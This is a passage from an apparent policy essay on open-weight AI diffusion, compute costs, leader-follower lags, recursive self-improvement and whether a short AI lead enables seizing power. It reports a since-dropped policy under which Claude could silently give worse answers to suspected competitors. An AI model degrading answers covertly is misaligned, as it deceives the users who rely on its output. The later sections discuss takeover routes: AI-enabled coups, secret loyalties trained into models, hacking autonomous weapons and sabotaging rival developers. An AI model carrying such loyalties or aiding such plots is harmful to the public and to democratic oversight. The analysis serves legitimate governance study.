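The private period could become longer if companies spend more time testing finished models or decide that some are too dangerous to sell. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it, but a company that delays training has no new model to use in the meantime. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the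 model acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the models already on sale are unaffected. Followers who do their own research could use the time to catch up, while those who depend on distilling Claude will have to wait longer for something new to copy.

Amodei has also proposed rules that would apply while a model is still private. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block internal use as well as sales. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. If they could publish the date a company first used each model internally, outsiders could calculate how long companies use models before releasing them, instead of inferring it from leaks and launch announcements.

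## Who can run and use the copied capabilities

Anyone can download a model's published weights, but using them requires a computer that can run the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, all of which must fit in the memory of AI chips for the model to answer at a useful speed. How widely a capability spreads therefore depends on who owns or can rent such machines, and on how much use each of these people or organizations can afford.

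### Chips for the largest open models

Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which keeps the calculation manageable, but it needs all of them in memory because different tokens use different parameters. Estimates of how many chips it needs range from 8 to 64 or more, mainly because some are for the minimum and others for the most efficient arrangement.

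*Kimi K3 from day zero* describes the minimum hardware that Umans, a self-funded company that sells access to open models, needed to run Kimi K3. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of chip memory, slightly less than the weights alone take up, so Umans needed either two of these servers or one with eight newer B300 chips, which has 2,304 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the same minimum. In it, the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, warn that the model "can barely fit" in a B300 server.

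Moonshot AI recommends 64 chips. Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, explains that large groups of closely connected chips run the model more efficiently. Mozilla also lists 64 or more chips, and Tom's Hardware reports its verdict that K3 is open but that most people who hold the weights can't run it. That is true of individuals, but an organisation that can accept lower efficiency needs only eight chips.

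NVIDIA's deployment recipes use 32 of its older H200 chips for one copy of K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that chips of this generation run the model poorly, partly because of its size and partly because nobody had yet written software tuned for K3 on those chips. A university that bought its machines a few years ago might have enough memory and still get poor results.

The hardware needed for the best open model is also growing. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* shows that Moonshot's earlier models, which have a trillion parameters, fit on four AMD chips, so one server can hold two copies. K3 fills a whole server of the same kind.

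Even so, Umans had K3 running on the day Moonshot published the weights, without an agreement or advance notice, and opened it to all customers within a week. Open weights can therefore reach small, skilled companies almost immediately. But Umans rented some of its servers from Amazon, so it still depended on one of the largest American technology companies.

### Models for smaller machines

In September 2026, the best open model for a single server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single chip scored 40, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them 10 and 23 points below the best model of any kind.

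The ten-point loss for one server is probably an overestimate. K3 runs on a single B300 machine and was only three points below the leader, so Mozilla evidently didn't count it as a one-server model. An organisation with that machine loses three points, but it also gets slower responses and can serve fewer users.

A model that runs on "a single chip" can also be too large for the hardware ordinary people own. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines, which needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory. It fits on one B300, but a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes.

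Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison covered models of up to 40 billion parameters on four public measures, including GPQA Diamond and the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no newer estimate as of the end of October 2026.

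Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. In experiments, the smallest models distilled from DeepSeek R1 kept much of its school mathematics but little of its science knowledge, which also suggests a longer delay. If private tests lengthened the measured lag for small models as much as they did for open models in general, it would be closer to one or two years, but this is a guess because nobody has made the comparison for small models.

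A capability that reaches home computers within a year or two has spread quickly, and no company or government can switch it off there. But that delay leaves the owner of a gaming card much too far behind to keep up with a leader whose advantage is supposed to last only months.

### The cost for an organisation of 1,000 people

Suppose a newspaper group or government agency with 1,000 employees wants to run its own copy of K3. Each employee sends 20 requests per working day, 250 days a year. Each request has 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the size Umans used in its tests.

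That makes 20 million output tokens a day, or about 690 a second over eight hours. In Umans' tests, one B300 server produced 552 tokens a second when handling 16 requests at once. Two servers, one processing the requests and the other generating the answers, produced 1,163 a second with 64 requests at once, and every user received at least 32 a second. Two servers would therefore run at about 60% of capacity on average, leaving some room for busy hours.

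The price of renting a B300 varies, and the table assumes $6 per chip per hour. Yearly cost is the number of chips × $6 × the number of hours. The last row uses Moonshot's own prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters. Metro Libre reports these as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Option | Chips | Hours a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
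| One server, always on | 8 | 8,760 | $420,000 |
| Two servers, always on | 16 | 8,760 | $841,000 |
| Two servers, ten hours per working day | 16 | 2,500 | $240,000 |
| The same tokens bought from Moonshot | none | none | $132,000 |

Running the model independently costs about six times as much as buying the same answers, or about twice as much if the organisation can return the servers every night. Most of the difference comes from idle chips, since a company that sells access can keep its chips busy with customers from every time zone. Umans cleared the stored results of earlier requests between test rounds, so real use, which repeats many documents, would probably need less computing than the tests did. An organisation that used K3 mainly as an agent on long tasks could need several times more computing.

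A large newspaper, a ministry or a national parliament can afford to run K3 independently at $841 per employee per year. A ten-person newsroom cannot, because it would still need a whole server and would pay $42,000 per person to keep it running. Such groups can use a smaller model or buy access to K3 from one of several hosts. If they buy access, they depend on companies but not on any particular one, because another host can offer the same weights.

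*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the slower rate, answers that the organisation can now buy from Moonshot for $132,000 would cost about $26,000 a year later. Mozilla's figures for models comparable to GPT-4 show a 60-fold fall in 45 months, a slower decline of about threefold a year. Mozilla also recorded the first increase in an open model's list price, by DeepSeek in August 2026. Meanwhile, the best models cost more to run. So old capabilities become cheap for almost everyone, but heavy use of the newest ones still depends on how much money a user has.

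### Usage and revenue

Between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter. Open models earned the other 4% but processed 20% of the tokens, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Mozilla's own summary pairs the 4% with "roughly a third" of usage, but that share seems to come from a later period. Business Standard dates it to late 2025 and gives one-fifth for May to September.

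Open models had 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, so closed models earned six times as much per token (96/80 divided by 4/20). This is consistent with Mozilla's separate finding that closed models cost nearly six times as much per request for comparable work.

Open models have gained ground since then. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Token counts exaggerate how many people use these models, because a coding agent can process more text in an afternoon than a chatbot user does in a year. In June, closed models still received more requests than open ones, and Google alone received 28.7% of all requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in requests for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, so these shares don't describe the whole market.

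The revenue matters for concentration because it pays for the next model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending grows about fourfold a year. Wide use of open models makes users less dependent on the leading developers, but it has done much less to reduce those developers' advantage in compute.

### Companies that adopt open models

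Most developers in Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 already use open models, but companies find it harder to put them into production, meaning regular use in a product or process. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Among organisations that had adopted open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

The difference is largest in big companies. According to Business Standard, firms with more than 1,000 employees had production rates of 73% for closed models and 57% for open ones, while firms with 2 to 50 employees had rates of 54% and 53%. Mozilla concludes that large firms can pay to overcome the difficulties of a closed model but not yet those of an open one. The developers named computing costs most often as an obstacle (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%). Only 17% complained that the models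 weren't good enough.

Outside help seems to matter a lot. Projects supported by an established vendor reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for projects that organisations built entirely by themselves. Support may not explain all of the difference, because organisations that do without a vendor may differ in other ways, such as attempting more unusual projects. Still, the gap suggests that a parliament or newspaper with the money for two servers could fail for lack of engineers.

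The organisations that get the most from open weights often already had a lot of computing power and expertise, as large technology companies do. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* describes how the payments company Stripe cut its costs for running models by 73% after moving to open ones, handling 50 million requests a day on a third of the chips it had needed before.

### The same weights and unequal compute

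Two organisations with identical weights can get very different performance from them. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A reasoning model does better on many problems when it thinks for longer, tries several approaches or checks its work, all of which take more inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. When developers improved models mainly by training larger ones, they paid for each improvement once and every user got it, whereas each user has to pay for extra inference on every task.

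Ord gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

If a user uses 100 times as much inference compute on a task, the model performs roughly as if its developer had pre-trained it with 25 times as much compute.

On the capability scale from section two, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. So 1.4 orders of magnitude are equivalent to 0.55 units, or about a year of progress at the frontier. Ord bases his 0.7 on estimates ranging from 0.5 to 1, which would give a range of 8 to 17 months. The capability gap between a rich user and a poor user of Kimi K3 could therefore be larger than the gap between K3 and the best closed model.

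The calculation is crude and applies best to tasks that take people a long time and have easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods of using extra compute stop helping after a point. The effect would also be smaller if developers continued to improve models mainly through training, and K3's size suggests that they haven't abandoned that approach.

Extra inference can also help followers. By the same rule, an organisation with a model six months behind could match the leader on suitable tasks by using about ten times as much compute on each. This may be worthwhile for a large company or a state with its own data centres, so open weights and abundant chips could nearly erase a short lag on the tasks it cares about most. A newspaper with two servers can do this for only a few questions a day.

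The same compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on compute, roughly 48,000 times the $841,000 that the invented organisation spends on K3. Anthropic uses much of its compute for training and for customers, but with even a small part of it, the company could run far more AI workers than any newspaper or parliament could, and they would use a better model.

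Ord first concluded that heavy use of inference would make open models much less valuable and less dangerous. In a more cautious revision in October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects open weights to matter only "somewhat" less, and warns that some misuse needs high performance on only a few tasks. Someone looking for information about a biological weapon can use a great deal of compute on one question, while a regulator, auditor or rival trying to keep a leader in check has to work on many questions for a long time. Unequal compute therefore weakens open models more as a check on powerful organisations than as a tool for a determined criminal.

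### Development, service and control

People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated may each mean something different by it, whether development (creating models), service (running them for others), or control (being able in practice to decide what they do). A few companies could develop all the best models while thousands of hosts ran them and millions of users directed them.

| | Closed frontier model | Kimi K3 |
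|---|---|---|
| Development | One company | One company |
| Service | The developer and its chosen partners | Any host with the hardware, within the licence |
| Control in ordinary use | Customers, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the model, or their customers |
| Control in a conflict | The developer, or a government with power over it | Whoever runs the model, or whoever owns the machines |

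Cloud customers have a good deal of control over computers they don't own. Amazon could shut down any server it rents out, but it relies on the rent and rarely interferes with how customers use the machines. On this view, control of AI can stay widely spread even if only a few companies develop and serve the models, and contracts and laws could protect that control further.

A company that controls development or service depends on its customers, which keeps it from cutting everyone off when the stakes are high enough. That dependence could shrink. If the company could earn more by using a model itself than by renting it out, it would have less reason to offer access. Customers' control through paid access is therefore least secure in the situation that people worried about concentrated power have in mind.

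In June 2026, Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable for about 20 days after an American export-control order, according to Business Standard. The organisations that relied on them had no say and no recourse. To cut off an open model in the same way, an order would have to reach every host and private copy. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest website for sharing models, similarly argues that governments can use open weights to adapt models under their own laws and rely less on foreign clouds.

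### The dispute over openness

In late July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. The signatures are weak evidence that the signers are committed to openness, because OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed.

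Konwinski gives a stronger reason to spread access. He argues that a company controlling access to the frontier starts to govern it. His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The defences against distillation described earlier raise the same problem, since a tool that stops rivals from copying a model also lets the model's owner decide who may compete.

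He doesn't think publishing weights is enough, and the research commons he proposes would also need public money and help from companies. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest developers, but hopes that having fewer resources would push it towards ideas they overlook. Given the estimates of catch-up speed, the commons could reasonably hope to stay within a year of the frontier, but it would be unlikely to lead.

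Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that authoritarian states will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He calls it "irrelevant" whether those models have open weights, though he is sometimes taken to argue that open releases strengthen such states. He writes that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

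Amodei treats misuse as a separate and secondary danger. He thinks openness can add to it, because it is hard to put safeguards on a model that anyone can alter, and impossible to recall it. He doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while defences would take years. He opposes a ban on open models and proposes mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which he thinks brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier.

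If the limits on chips and distillation worked, American developers would keep each capability to themselves for longer, and Anthropic would be among those to benefit. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect its business. But for anyone who relies on fast copying to restrain a dominant American company or government, a longer lag is a drawback, even if it also makes a Chinese victory less likely. Amodei focuses on which country leads and gives little weight to what the leader might do at home.

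According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks claims that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, and that a regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on without a regulator. Amodei's July text is less restrictive than this, since it calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They do disagree about testing, though, and tests that delay every release would also lengthen the time in which only the developer has a model.

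There is also a case against restricting the spread at all. Rivals can learn just from knowing that something is possible, the main training methods are widely understood, and Chinese developers have made real improvements of their own. Weights that are already public also become more useful as people build better scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Restrictions might therefore delay the spread by only a few months, and the best use of that time would be to give defenders wide access to AI so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

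The case is strong for cyberattacks, because whether a model can break into a hospital's network depends on the model's capability and the hospital's defenses, not on how far the model is behind the frontier. Repairing software also gives some protection against attacks by a dominant developer, but it would do little against a developer that gained power through wealth, lobbying or a government's dependence on its services.

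The prediction that restrictions will fail is less certain than it was in mid-2026. At that point, hiding reasoning traces had not widened the gap, which supported the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have since introduced much stronger defences, but their effect on the gap may not be visible before spring 2027.

### Whether rivals are a check or a larger elite

A rival restrains a leader only if it would lose from the leader's success, can find out what the leader is doing and has some means of stopping it. In the market, the leading companies meet these conditions fairly well. A company that raises its prices or degrades its service loses customers to others, and cheap open models have made it easier for customers to switch.

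AI companies oppose one another less reliably in politics than in the market. They lobby together when their interests align, as in the July letter, though Anthropic's refusal to sign shows that their interests sometimes differ. They also can't see inside one another's private systems, so if one used its internal models to influence an election, the others would probably learn of it no sooner than the press.

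American companies are also all subject to the same government. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline could apply to several of them at once, so competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives little protection against a president who wants to use AI against domestic opponents. Chinese open models are outside American control, and an American newspaper that had already downloaded one could keep using it, but only if it could get the chips to run it.

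Rival states have stronger reasons to oppose each other. A China that is a few months behind can probably prevent the United States from gaining lasting military superiority, or at least make it much harder, and the same is true in reverse. But neither state protects the other's citizens. A strong model held by the Chinese government doesn't help an American court examine a company, and American models don't help a dissident in Beijing. Amodei's fear of repression at home would apply to a state slightly behind the frontier as much as to the leader, since a government can watch its own people with last year's model.

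A handful of companies and states can check one another and still be an elite in relation to everyone else. The organisations most likely to restrain them on the public's behalf, such as courts, legislatures, newspapers and opposition parties, have some access to the capabilities that have spread. The larger ones can afford to run a model close to the frontier, so no single company can deny them the use of one. They can use it to read documents, investigate and defend their networks. But a copy of K3 doesn't give them the leading developer's data, its unreleased models or the right to inspect it. Those require laws.

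Another company with the same kind of investors, customers and government as the leader would add competition, but it would probably have similar reasons to stay silent in a political crisis. A well-funded public commons like the one Konwinski proposes could be a weaker competitor but a better check on the leader, provided that the government funding it could not tell it what to publish.

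## Whether a lead of a few months is enough to take or keep power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of what a lead in AI might be worth. He asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the book's chapter on this question in *Superintelligence 7*, where one participant summarised the term as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

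Bostrom's answer depends on the length of the takeoff, his term for the leading system's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a rival a few months behind will probably not have begun its own by the time the leader's ends. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. So a lead of a few months is enough only if the leader can do what it needs to do before others catch up.

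### Earlier technological leads

Bostrom compared AI with several twentieth-century races for weapons and spaceflight. The dates of four such races give an idea of the usual lags.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
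| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

None of these leads produced lasting dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet in that time communists backed by Moscow took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

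The reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have done more with its nuclear monopoly. One participant thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in the war with Germany, and that American bombers would have had to get past a fairly good air force. According to declassified figures, the United States had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A third participant said that a government facing even odds of dominance and destruction would probably not take the gamble.

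Some lessons from the US nuclear monopoly apply to AI. A leader can have a technology to itself and still lack the quantity, the delivery systems or the will to use it decisively. Forecasts of how soon rivals will catch up can also be badly wrong. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly is weaker in other respects. Each bomb required scarce material, while a company can copy an AI model in minutes and is limited only by the chips it has to run the copies. Having the bomb did not make American scientists much faster at inventing the next weapon, but a lead in AI might speed up research of every kind. The American monopoly also belonged to a government that needed the consent of its voters and allies. KatjaGrace noted that a small group inside the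 project would have found it hard to dominate the world by the same route.

*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison is awkward because the nuclear lead was long and still did not settle the contest. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the case where AI is only as important as electricity or cars. Thomas Edison arguably won the race for electricity and got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same. Whether AI is more like electricity or something without precedent depends largely on whether it accelerates its own development.

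### The same lag when progress speeds up

If a follower reaches every capability L months after the leader, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, then on any date the leader's models can do tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's can.

| Doubling time | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
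| 1 month | 16-fold | 256-fold |

The gap takes time to widen. If the leader's doubling time dropped from four months to one today, and the follower kept reaching each level exactly four months late, the gap would change as follows.

| Months from today | Doublings by the leader in the last 4 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1.75 | 3.4-fold |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.7-fold |
| 3 | 3.25 | 9.5-fold |
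| 4 | 4 | 16-fold |

The backward-looking lag is four months in every row, but the leader's advantage in task length grows eightfold. Task length is only one measure of capability, and nobody knows how much political or military strength a 16-fold difference in it would give.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that the lag stays fixed. If a follower lags only because it has less compute, and it learns of better methods as soon as the leader does, faster improvement in methods shortens its lag. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and compute grows fivefold a year for both. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the follower is about 10 months behind. If methods improved four times as fast, so that the compute needed fell 81-fold a year, it would be less than 5 months behind. The leader would still have ten times the follower's compute,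 so it would not have pulled away.

Delays that don't depend on compute, such as private use by the leader and the time rivals need for training, are more worrying. If a follower begins a three-month training run on the day the leader releases a model, and capability doubles every month, the leader will be eight times as capable as that model when the follower finishes. So the danger from faster progress depends mainly on whether new methods leak. Methods that the leader's AI systems discover on its own machines might leak less than methods discovered by researchers who publish papers and change jobs.

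### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so a better model can help to build the next one sooner. People often call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a stricter condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to make progress speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. To estimate how close AI is to this point, they multiply three quantities:

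loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better methods

If the result is above 1, each improvement causes a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the feedback still helps, but each improvement causes a smaller one, so the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on research have each grown about threefold a year. The relationship between compute and capability scores implies that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the ECI. The loop strength therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop strength would exceed 1 if switching to the newer model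 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Reported productivity gains are smaller than that. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly 12-fold productivity gain over the same 16 points. The reported gain is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. By this estimate, an initial 1% improvement eventually grows to about 2.3% through feedback.

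Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would make the loop strength only 0.14 to 0.28 over the same range. However, the benefit per point has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points could understate the benefit of the latest points.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists a newer estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would pass it. But research effort may have grown much faster recently, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls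 their estimates "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies' own measures show

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent. Code per person has risen eightfold. The increase is weak evidence of faster research, because researchers can produce eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, and some of the extra code may be for experiments that weren't worth running before.

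Anthropic has a more relevant measure of the quality of research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than human researchers 50% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic designed this comparison and has an interest in its result, but the comparison tests judgement, which many people expect to be the last part of research to be automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as bringing great benefits to science and health care, but also a greater risk of people losing control of AI.

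The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). Willison suspects that the final jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures spending, not research output, and a company can let its staff use its own models for free. Still, if employees were already using Astra in late July, they had it over a month before customers did.

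### Why the feedback might fade

METR tested AI agents on a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had cut the training time 33-fold through 82 improvements, and METR's very uncertain estimate was that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions when they started from an already highly optimised version. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

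In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is fruit on the low branches, but it may not be able to reach the top of the tree. On this model, a leader that gets a better agent would make a batch of easy improvements and then slow down. A follower that gets a similar agent a few months later could make the same improvements.

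Bottlenecks could have a similar effect. Suppose training a model consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further progress depends on the second process. The leader might also run short of compute for experiments, or find that its new methods only work well in training runs larger than it can afford.

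The effect of a lead also depends on how quickly each improvement in AI capability speeds up further research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. As an invented example, suppose each round of improvement makes research 50% faster. If a round takes two months, a four-month lead allows two rounds, which make research 2.25 times as fast. If a round takes two weeks, the same lead allows eight, which make research about 26 times as fast. Training a large new model takes months, so very short rounds would have to come from quicker changes, such as better tools or small updates to an existing model.

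Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI progress to speed up first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then have much better AI for hacking without comparable progress in persuading people, running an army or managing an economy. That kind of lead would help with some ways of taking power much more than others.

In August 2025, experts surveyed for METR gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. If the length of tasks AI can complete accelerated in proportion, it would double about every six weeks, and a four-month lag would mean an eightfold gap. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

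Current evidence suggests that the feedback gives leaders moderate help and that a four-month lead is worth roughly one doubling of task length. But the chance of a large acceleration in the next few years is too high to safely assume this will remain true. Reassurance that depends on the current pace of progress would fail when a lead became most valuable.

### How long it would take to make a lead permanent

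How much time the leader has depends on which rival it needs to stay ahead of. Going by the ECI scores of September 2026, the nearest American company was less than two months behind. The best open and Chinese models are about 4 to 6 months behind in general ability on public measures, 6 to 8 in the skills most useful for taking power, and perhaps 10 behind the leader's unreleased models. The following estimates are rough judgements based on how long comparable events have taken.

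| Route | Time for the main act | Preparation | Would a lead of 2 to 10 months be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with AI help | Hours or days | Months, to win over or get around enough of the armed forces | Possibly, with support inside the state |
| Coup through hacked autonomous weapons | Hours or days | Years, until armies depend on such weapons | Not today, but possibly later |
| Sabotage of rival developers | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Yes for one attack, but rivals can recover |
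| Buying up chips and signing long contracts | Weeks | One to three years to build data centres | Yes to sign, but the benefits arrive slowly |
| Changing laws or replacing officials | Days by decree, years by legislation | Control of the government | Mostly for those already in power |

### Seizing a state from within

Coups are usually quick. The hardliners' attempt to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 collapsed after three days, and the Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 was over within a day. A plotter therefore needs an AI advantage at the right moment, not one that lasts for years.

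Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that make such a coup more likely. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader. They could also have secret loyalties built in during training. And a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Only exclusive access depends directly on a lead over other developers. A head of state who commands an army of obedient machines needs them to be good enough to control the country, whether or not another company has equally good ones. Secret loyalties depend on people trusting and using the model, and can remain in place long after rivals have caught up.

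*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the risk of exclusive access to Claude Mythos. It repeats Forethought's warning that someone with advanced cyber skills might disable some autonomous weapons and take over others during a constitutional crisis. According to the post, past coups have succeeded with very few military resources and excellent timing. But taking power by hacking weapons is possible only once armies widely use fully autonomous ones. Until then, a hacker who controls a country's computers still has to deal with soldiers who may refuse orders.

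Once such weapons are common, a lead of a few months could be enough to take or keep power. The leader would have some time to find weaknesses that defenders could not yet find with their own models. It would help if defenders got the same model as early as the leader's own staff, as some did under Project Glasswing, but a plotter inside the company or government would have little reason to share its best tools. A company that keeps releasing the best model can also use each new lead to continue preparations it began during the last one.

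### Disabling rivals

A leader could try to make its lead permanent by sabotaging its competitors. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. Similarly, deleting a rival's models or ruining a training run might set the rival back several months. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep attacking or destroy something much slower to replace, such as a chip factory.

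Joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed that the difference in cyber skill between leader and follower can be large enough to matter. But this doesn't mean that the leading models could shut down a well-defended data centre. A company that attacked a foreign developer would also risk retaliation from a state, and superior software would be poor protection against a state with nuclear weapons.

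Governments can stop companies in their own country by simpler means. The American export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline required no AI. A company that persuaded its government to close down its domestic rivals, or a government that took over one company and banned the others, could eliminate much of the nearest competition within days. Developers in other countries would remain, but their models might be illegal to use.

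### Locking in chips, contracts and staff

A leader can also use the revenue from a short lead to extend it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better models. They think this obviously already happens within individual companies, but expect such economic loops to act more slowly than AI's direct help with research.

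By the formula for the lag, if compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a capability falls threefold, each doubling of the leader's advantage in compute adds about three months to the follower's lag. A company that signed contracts for scarce chips during a four-month lead, and so went from twice its rival's compute to four times, would extend its lead from about three months to about six. It would get the chips over the following years, long after the model that funded them was out of date. To pull far ahead, the leader has to win such contracts repeatedly, and it also faces physical and political limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

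Customers can become dependent in similar ways. A ministry that builds its systems around one company's AI may keep paying for it after equally good alternatives appear, because switching is expensive and its staff know only that system. If it has also dismissed the people who used to do the work, it may no longer be able to judge the alternatives. A lead of a few months could be enough to cause this if the ministry chose its supplier during that lead, but government purchasing is usually slow enough for rivals to catch up before the ministry signs a contract.

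An advantage written into law is the most durable but normally takes the longest to obtain. The European Union's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. A company that wants a law to exclude its rivals therefore needs influence that lasts much longer than a technical lead. Only governments have emergency powers, which are far quicker.

### Why a short lead might still be too little

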